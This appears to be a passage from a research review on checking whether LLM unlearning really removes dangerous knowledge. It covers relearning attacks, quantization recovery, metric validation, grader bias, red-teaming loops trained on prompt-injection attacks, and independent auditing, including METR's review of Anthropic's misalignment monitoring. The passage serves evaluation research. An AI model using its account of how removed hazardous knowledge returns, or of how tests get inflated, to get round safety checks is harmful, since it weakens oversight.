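The closest experiment to a loop with a fresh test is the repair loop in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, which concerns knowledge that the model should *keep*. The first round added 600 of the distant questions and 100 of the nearby ones to the retain set. The share of very poor answers on those 600 distant questions fell from 89.7% to 62.0%. On a fresh set of distant questions found by a new search, the share was 87.1%, hardly better than the 89.4% in the original search. The comparison is unfair because a search for failures will usually find some,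 but the result looks like score inflation on the retain side.

The nearby questions allow a fairer comparison. The model trained on 100 of the 161, leaving 61 held out. The average score on those 61, calculated from the published averages, rose from about 3.5 to 6.2 out of 10, as much as on the other 100. In that round, the gain seems to have carried over fully to new questions of the same kind. After the next round, the average for all 161 fell to 2.4, lower than before the repairs began, even though the same 100 questions were still in the retain set. Luck may account for much of this. When the researchers repeated a version of the same unlearning method with different random seeds, the average on these questions had a standard deviation of about 2 points. A developer running a loop would therefore need to repeat the held-out test after every round, and probably repeat the rounds themselves,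 before crediting any change to the new data.

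## Does a low score on new questions mean that the knowledge is gone?

A model that fails every held-out question on a subject, in every format, may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in its parameters without using it to answer. The difference matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further, and a little training may bring the answers back. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts returned at rates well above zero under three recovery methods, even on direct questions.

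Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give absence a precise meaning. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Now imagine a world in which the answer was 1949. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the finished model's parameters should look the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained parameters and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

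I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for billions of parameters, so Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to estimate it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Other researchers had already measured how quickly unlearned models relearn. But if a model recovers after 50 steps of training, it's hard to say whether that is fast enough to suggest that the knowledge was still there. And if the training includes the facts on the test, the model may have learned them again.

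Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Relearning the year of the first Moon landing doesn't help a model work out when the World Health Organization was founded. If the retrained model gets that year right, the year was probably still in its parameters after unlearning.

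They used Llama-3-8B for most experiments, with 157 facts in each fifth, and tried gradient ascent with retain training, RMU and training on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that shared information. The models unlearned plain text, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. The result is a ratio:

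recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%.

The 88% slightly overstates the attack's success, because the ratio counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's margin over chance. Deeb and Roger also reported results from the training settings and stopping points that gave the highest test accuracy. Neither point changes the conclusion that these methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

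They also tried the test on a model that they knew still had the knowledge after unlearning. They first taught it the birthdays of invented people while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it got 98% right. Then they made it unlearn the birthdays while keeping the first half fixed, so the unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy fell to 35%, then rose to 83% after they retrained the model on other birthdays.

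A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not recover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so Deeb and Roger say it can't be used for skills such as coding. That is a serious gap for a loop like UNCD-Agent, since breaking into a network is partly a skill.

Ordinary unlearning did much better on the invented birthdays than on real knowledge. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is about what a model that had never seen them would get. This agrees with Chew and colleagues' finding that planted facts are easier to remove.

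### What later methods achieve

Most methods still fail to keep scores low after further training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B produced by nine methods, including RMU, NPO and ELM. The models had scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP's biology questions, but brief retraining could bring all of them back above 60%.

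Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, report some progress in making unlearning harder to reverse. They argue that it is easy to reverse because of the part of the model's activity it usually changes. The strongest patterns in a model's activations on dangerous biology text mostly reflect common words and broad terms such as "virus", which also appear in harmless text. Among the patterns they analysed, existing methods put 33% to 41% of their changes into the 50 strongest. Retraining put 34% of its changes there too, so it easily reversed the unlearning. RepSelect damps those patterns before each update and puts only about 6% of its changes there.

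Sondej and colleagues used separate data for unlearning, retraining and testing, and gave every method the same limit on how much it could disturb ordinary text. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the right answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of five older methods. Those multiples are large partly because the older methods did so little. On WMDP biology with Llama, only RepSelect achieved meaningful unlearning within the limit.

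Sondej and colleagues tuned every method, including their own, to do well under the retraining attack. This was fair to the older methods, but it made the attack an operational test. They also tried an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked, but that attacker did no better than the ordinary one. During tuning, they noticed that longer unlearning runs lowered the score further before retraining but held up worse after it. A test-and-unlearn loop that runs until its own score stops falling could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

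*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds a step after ordinary unlearning. The method adds noise to the parameters of a copy of the model, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy can learn knowledge that still shows in those outputs, but is less likely to inherit knowledge that doesn't. It resists relearning almost as well as a model retrained on filtered data. The method needs less computing power than that retraining, but considerably more than other unlearning methods.

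*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) instead changes how each training step updates the model. Throughout the retraining, its version of NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the forget set. In one comparison of eight methods, *BLADE* (2026) leaked the least forgotten information, with a score of 0.010 against 0.615 for the next best. Its performance still worsened when its developers retrained the model on the forget set.

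A model can also be slow to relearn without having lost any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues built a method that rescales parts of a model and adds layers to compensate, so that its answers stay the same but further training becomes very slow. The method removes no knowledge, yet the model would get an excellent score on a test that only counted training steps. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defences, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

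### When the test teaches the model

An obvious objection to the BLADE result is that retraining a model on its forget set teaches it the material again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can happen even when the retraining data looks unrelated to the test.

They used TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark about 200 invented authors, and generated ten multiple-choice questions on each. They then trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 couldn't have learned about these authors before this training, but its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. It may have picked up patterns in how the right answers were written. Because each author had ten questions, some of the remaining ones may also have been about authors covered in the training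 questions. In either case, an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that unlearning had left the knowledge in place.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. In an earlier attack, researchers had optimised a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that brought an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. The model had about 32,000 tokens to choose from, so the prompt could carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits of information. Storing the right answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes

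1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

In principle, the prompt could therefore have contained the answers. But this is only an upper limit, and the researchers had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to all the others. In a better experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then gave the prompt to an ordinary copy, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the prompt carried answers over, though it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

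The scoring method also matters. After retraining, unlearned models recovered their WMDP accuracy when scored by their most probable answer letter, but often not when scored by the probability of each answer's full text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO.

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should put as little new information as possible into the model and should reflect how people will use the model. They also recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information their test could have added.

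Deeb and Roger's design addresses much of the first concern because it never trains on the facts it tests. The Phi-1.5 experiment shows that this may not be enough, because different facts can still share patterns. The remedy is to give the same retraining to a control model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birthdays, and the control reached at most 31.2%, while the model with hidden birthdays reached 83%. Patterns in the questions may explain the control's 6 points above chance, but they can't explain the 52-point gap between the two models.

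The amount of training matters too. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tiny amount of training on harmless text raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to over a thousand questions about dangerous biology.

A control for real knowledge is harder to get, because somebody has to train a second model without the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, along with copies saved partway through training, so researchers can run this control at least at a modest size. Suppose they made the unfiltered model unlearn biology until both versions scored 28%, then retrained both the same way. If the unlearned model's score rose to 60% and the filtered model's to 36%, 8 points of the unlearned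 model's 32-point rise could be new learning, and the other 24 would suggest knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

### Why forgotten answers return

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the retraining data often matters more than its subject. They made a Llama model unlearn ten of the TOFU authors, then retrained it separately on two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, and in one case it restored names when the first set restored none.

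These results are also hard to attribute to new learning, because one invented author's name gives no clue to another's. They suggest that the model had learned to block a type of question. When Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget data in varied sentence structures before unlearning, much less of the knowledge came back. In loops where a language model writes all the forget data from one prompt, thousands of similarly phrased samples may encourage this kind of blocking.

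Compression can restore knowledge without any retraining. To save memory, developers often store each of a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 values. This rounding, called quantization, gives the model no new information about the forget set, so Feng and colleagues' objection doesn't apply.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why rounding can undo unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrowest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. They estimate that unlearning, which spreads its changes across eight billion parameters, can move each parameter by only about 0.000002 without doing too much damage elsewhere. Most changes of that size vanish in the rounding. After compression, accuracy on WMDP biology rose by up to 5 points according to the abstract, and by 6 to 7 points according to the introduction.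 An earlier study they cite found recovery of up to 83%.

Some methods seemed to survive compression, but mainly because they had hardly changed the model. At standard settings, they had lowered accuracy on the forgotten material by an average of 1.6 points. Sadhu and colleagues designed a method that concentrates its changes on about 3% of the parameters and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. With it, compression *lowered* the biology score by another 4 points, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original.

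### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers use dozens of metrics to decide whether a model has forgotten something. To find out which ones work, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built models that they knew had or had not been taught certain facts. They trained 30 small Llama models on material that included facts about a group of TOFU authors, presented as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and gave another 30 similar training without those facts.

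A good metric should give higher scores to models that know the facts than to models that don't. The separation score is the probability that the metric correctly ranks two models picked at random, one from each group. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Dorna and colleagues then took about 400 unlearned models and discarded those that had lost too much general ability or that the metric said had not forgotten enough. They compressed or retrained the rest. For retraining, a metric's score is

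R = change in a model that never had the facts / change in the unlearned model,

with a maximum of 1. If retraining raises the metric by 0.1 for a model that never had the facts and by 0.4 for an unlearned one, R is 0.25. The metric had passed the unlearned model, yet the knowledge returned four times as fast as it could be learned afresh.

| Metric | Separation | Compression | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
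| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs before it can finish it) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio (how probable right answers are compared with wrong ones) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference (whether a text seems to have been in the training data) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

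No metric did well on everything. Truth ratio separated the two groups best but was among the worst at predicting whether knowledge would come back. Extraction strength had the best overall balance.

Another of their results shows why the lowest possible score is the wrong target. They combined four metrics into a forgetting score, on which higher numbers mean less sign of the forgotten facts. A model that had never seen the facts scored 0.31. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.32, while gradient ascent with retain training scored 0.97. A developer who maximised this score would choose gradient ascent, although SimNPO made the model behave much more like one that had never seen the facts.

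### Measuring what remains inside

All the metrics in the table depend on what a model outputs or how probable it finds a text. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look at what happens on the way to an answer. Activation patching means copying activations from one model into another while both process the same text. Their method uses the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never had the facts. It works one layer at a time:

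1. Give the original model a question with its right answer, and record how probable it finds that answer.
2. Replace its activations at one layer with those of the model that never had the fact. The answer becomes less probable, and the drop in its log-probability, Δ₁, shows how much the original model's knowledge matters at that layer.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call this drop Δ₂.

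If unlearning erased the fact at that layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the fact is still there, the original model can read it from the copied activations, and Δ₂ will be close to zero. The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1, is therefore the share erased. The Unlearning Depth Score for a fact is a weighted average over the layers where Δ₁ is large enough to matter:

UDS = Σ Δ₁ · (Δ₂/Δ₁) / Σ Δ₁.

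In one example, a model was trained to answer "I don't know" so that it would forget that an author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, Δ₁ was 1.299 and Δ₂ was 0.299, so only 23% of the knowledge was gone. The score over all the relevant layers was 0.209. The logit lens, an older technique that passes each layer's activations directly to the model's output stage, gave 0.801 for the same fact. Unlearning had apparently changed the information into a form that the output stage couldn't decode but the original model's later layers could.

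Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on groups of 30 models with and without the facts, as in OpenUnlearning. Their own metric separated the two groups best, scoring 0.971, ahead of truth ratio at 0.947 and extraction strength at 0.891. It was also the most stable overall under compression and retraining in tests on 150 unlearned models, though they had revised the stability formula themselves. They also scored models trained without part of the forget set. A small model trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and one trained without half scored 0.496.

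These results are impressive, but they all come from TOFU, which uses short answers about invented authors. The method also requires a model that never had the knowledge, and the developer of a large commercial model is unlikely to have one. Without it, the third step alone ranks unlearned models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.994), but it can't show when removal is complete. Song and colleagues' experiment with an audit of activations suggests that the measure would also lose much of its value if developers began training against it.

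### Keeping the knowledge out during training

Filtering the training data is attractive because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did resist attempts to restore the knowledge for far longer than unlearned ones, but the protection is still modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would cost under $100 in computing, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it.

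Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. The effect and the cost of reversing it both grew with the size of the model, but even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, reversing it cost only about $80.

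In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by adding unlearning to the original training. They removed the most medical 20% of a large collection of web text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which pushed the model away from medical knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of medicine.

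They then trained each model on medical research papers until it predicted such text as well as a model whose training data had not been filtered. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
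| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the required training by just over 20, while adding RMU after training increased it by about 50%. Suppression's advantage grew with each step up in model size. The models lost little general ability, but they got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The budgets are tiny, however. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model was originally trained on, and every model in the study eventually caught up. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from a single random starting point and don't claim that the trend holds for larger models or for truly dangerous knowledge.

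Their result also complicates the relearning test. The filtered model is roughly the control, since it was trained on little medical text and has to learn most of the subject afresh. The suppressed model took 20 times longer to learn the subject than the filtered model did, and missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Suppression must have made the subject harder to learn, which is useful for safety but is different from lacking the knowledge.

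One of Glarou and Jaggi's smaller experiments shows that the initial damage can be a poor guide to either property. The program that adjusts the model's parameters, called the optimiser, keeps a running record of earlier steps. They compared a version in which ordinary training and suppression shared this record with one in which each had its own. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing the record raised the prediction error on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate records, so sharing seemed to have removed far more. But both versions took about 1.6 times as much retraining as filtering alone, because nearly all the extra damage from sharing disappeared within the first few steps.

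## How independent must the checker be?

Retraining and new questions can uncover knowledge that a loop's own score does not detect, but someone still has to write those questions, grade the answers and decide what to publish. In UNCD-Agent's trial, GPT-4o both wrote the test and selected the extra training data. A developer could give some of these jobs to a different model or a different organisation. Researchers have measured the effects of both kinds of separation, but hardly ever for unlearning.

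### Graders that favour their own students

When a model writes out its answers in full, developers often use another language model to grade them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the Li and colleagues who built WMDP) tested whether such a judge favours models trained on text the judge wrote. They call the effect preference leakage because the judge's preferences reach the model under test through its training data.

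GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used these models as teachers, training a separate student copy of Mistral-7B on each one's answers, and did the same with a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Two students then answered the same questions, and the teachers judged whose answers were better.

Write W(i, j) for the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when student *j*'s teacher is the judge. A student's average over the two judges is

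A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2,

and the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ · { [W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i) }.

Each term in the braces measures how far a student's win rate rises above its average when its teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 62% of comparisons. GPT-4o's student wins 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% when Gemini does, for an average of 50%. Since 62 is 24% more than 50, and the calculation is the same for Gemini's student, the score is 24%. If the judges agreed on how often each student won, the score would be zero.

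The real score for those two teachers, with Mistral students, was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then replaced the judges or the data writers with related models:

| How the judge relates to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
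| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Putting another model between the judge and the student hardly reduced the bias, but using a more distantly related judge reduced it much more. Part of that drop may have occurred because the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker models. They may judge more erratically, which would pull every win rate towards 50% and the score towards zero.

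The table also covers only one pair of teachers and one student model. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Scores this close to zero don't show that the judges are neutral, because the formula compares two judges only with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same kind of answer, each will favour both students, and the score will be close to zero. Pairing Gemini with either of them gave scores of 16.4% to 27.9%. So a developer would have to check whether a grader from another company has different biases.

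These preferences seem to be largely about style and layout. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges don't seem to detect this favoritism. When asked to pick out their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, whereas a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Instructing a judge to be fair is therefore unlikely to help much. In a separate test against human judgments, changing the prompt barely changed a measure of one-sided errors (18.3, compared with 17.8), while correcting the judge's scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

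These findings concern which answer a judge prefers, so in unlearning they matter most for graded written answers, especially those testing knowledge the model should keep. If GPT-4o writes the retain text and then grades the model's answers for quality, the model may get credit for sounding like GPT-4o. This may be less of a problem when the judge checks only whether an answer contains a forbidden fact, since that is a narrower question and Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

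Four-choice tests such as UNCD's avoid this bias because they are scored against an answer key, but changing the grader cannot fix gaps that the test and the training data share.

Leakage also depends on the training method. It averaged 23.6% when students imitated a teacher's text, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose which answers the students should learn to prefer or avoid. Most unlearning instead pushes a model *away* from the forget text, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

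### Training with one grader and testing with another

An obvious remedy is to keep the grader whose scores guided training out of the final test. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) did this with agents, models that take actions through software tools. In each of its 144 simulated tasks, a legitimate request carries some risk. In one, the user asks for as much disk space as possible, and a careless agent might delete important files.

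OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored agents' behaviour from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut trained four open models to prefer high-scoring behaviour on 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72, repeating this with three random splits. Models trained on one scorer's ratings were graded by the other scorer.

He wanted to know whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. If S is the safety score after a given kind of training, the share that survives is

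persistence = (S_safety then helpfulness − S_helpfulness only) / (S_safety only − S_helpfulness only).

A value of 0 means the later training erased the gain, and 1 means it left the gain intact. The average was 0.84, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. The tasks were new and a different grader marked them, so the models are unlikely to have achieved these scores just by learning what the first grader rewarded on familiar tasks.

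The final grader wasn't fully independent of the training. Plaut built the training data from the behaviour of 27 models, including both graders, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, which leaves some room for preference leakage. The graders also used the same instructions and the same prepared list of risks for each task, so both could miss a danger that wasn't on the list. Plaut's main results don't include scores from the grader that had guided the training, so they don't show how much inflation switching graders prevented. The inflation may have been small, since he used the same kind of preference training for which Li and colleagues found only 5.2% leakage.

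The outside grader has to score the model both before and after unlearning, because two graders can score the same model differently. Before any of Plaut's training, Qwen gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety score of 1.39, while GPT-5 mini gave it 0.90. A developer who used Qwen before unlearning and GPT-5 mini afterwards would see a drop of about half a point even if the model hadn't changed.

### Loops that train on their own attacks

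A system can arguably write its own tests and training data and still make real improvements. The best evidence comes from red teaming, in which people or models attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Some developers now run this as a loop, where one model finds attacks and another trains to withstand them.

In Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), *AutoRed*, a language model wrote thousands of harmful requests. The team trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 of them, paired with refusals by GPT-4o, along with 7,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on a harder set of AutoRed's own requests and on three sets from other researchers:

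| Test set | Successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed's harder requests | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| CodeChameleon | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails | 1.57% | 0.14% |

The improvement carried over to ReNeLLM, a set the model had not trained on, where successful attacks fell by 57%. On AutoRed's own requests, they fell by 99.5%. A developer with only that test would have thought the problem was practically solved, even though almost a fifth of the ReNeLLM attacks still worked. Attacks from the other two outside sets rarely worked even before training, so they provide little evidence.

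OpenAI has run a much larger loop. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. They concentrated on prompt injection, in which material from an untrusted source contains instructions meant to divert a model from its task.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, with a high of 89%. When GPT-Red made fresh attempts in a setting copied from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written for that competition in 2025. One appeared to succeed, but staff judged that to be a grading error, and none of the others worked.

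The attacks written by people are the best evidence here, because GPT-Red had no part in them. But they were old, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. On one difficult category of GPT-Red's own attacks, the defence success rate rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and used GPT-Red for both training and tracking progress. If staff adjusted the training in response to the held-out scores, those scores no longer meet the second condition for a held-out test.

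Training the attacker against several defending models may help to explain the good results. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using several defenders encouraged more variety. A test-and-unlearn loop that works on one model with one data-writing prompt lacks this source of variety.

These loops suggest that self-generated training data can be useful. But we know that AutoRed's training carried over, and how far, only because Diao's team also used other people's tests. Both projects also taught models to behave differently, by refusing a request or ignoring an instruction, whereas unlearning has to remove knowledge.

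### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company can use a different grader and still choose which results to publish. The best experiment on this problem comes from pollution auditing. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

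Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do it. Under rules meant to prevent abuse, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently didn't take them.

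All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part. For a random half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
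4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below that limit. The new system cut false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and was now more likely to find out about them.

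Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from changing who appointed the auditors, who paid them, whether anybody checked their work and whether they were paid for accuracy, rather than from finding more honest auditors. The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

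An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator, and can pick another next time, is in the same position as a plant under the old system. A back-check would be easier for a model than for a factory, whose pollution changes from week to week. The developer can save the exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same questions on it.

But back-checks in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed on what to measure. If a second team gets the same 27% on the same questions, the auditor reported the score honestly. The score may still make the removal look more complete than it is, because the questions may cover only four of ten dangerous skills. The Gujarat reforms were designed only to secure honest reporting, and a good test is a separate requirement.

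### Outside review of an AI company

Anthropic's recent dealings with METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, show how outside review works at a leading AI company. Although these dealings concern risk reports rather than tests of unlearning, they raise much the same problems of access and independence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. It includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well spot weak arguments, but Claude isn't an independent reviewer here because the report assesses its own risks.

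In October, METR published its assessment of the same argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

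The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reader with only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring.

The terms of the review were not ideal. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after feedback and did not change its conclusions.

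METR had far more access for two documents it published in November about the risk that AI models will dangerously speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

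The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts could have helped choose between them if they had been able to see the evidence.

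METR published its October review without redactions, but it had seen relatively little. In November it saw much more but could publish only a minority of the evidence that had persuaded it. Any outside check on dangerous capabilities is likely to face the same trade-off between access and disclosure.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough because it has too few staff, they are too close to the people they assess, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had promised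 embedded evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

The criticism about authority is the strongest. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this kind of power can affect what auditors report. The evidence on social ties is less clear, because METR has repeatedly published unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated, so METR has at least some influence. Nobody knows whether a reviewer with no ties would have been harsher, since no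 second team has repeated METR's work as the back-checkers repeated the auditors' work in Gujarat.

### What outsiders need

An outside team can ask an unlearned model new questions without special access, but it has to retrain the model to run a relearning test and read the model's activations to measure what knowledge remains inside. Without that deeper access, even a fully independent team could miss knowledge that returns after a few minutes of training. The developer could keep the model on its own computers and let the team run its tests there, but the team would then have to trust the developer to provide the right model.

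Checkers also need to know the subject, because someone has to judge which virology questions are dangerous and whether a vague answer would help an attacker. People who can do this are scarce and expensive, and many of those who also understand language models work for AI companies or know people who do. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to the industry might leave an independent team without enough expertise to do the job well.

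### The price of a secret test

Secrecy is harder to judge. There are good reasons to keep a test of dangerous knowledge private. A detailed public test could teach attackers something, and a developer can't train towards questions it has never seen, so a private test stays useful for longer when it is reused.

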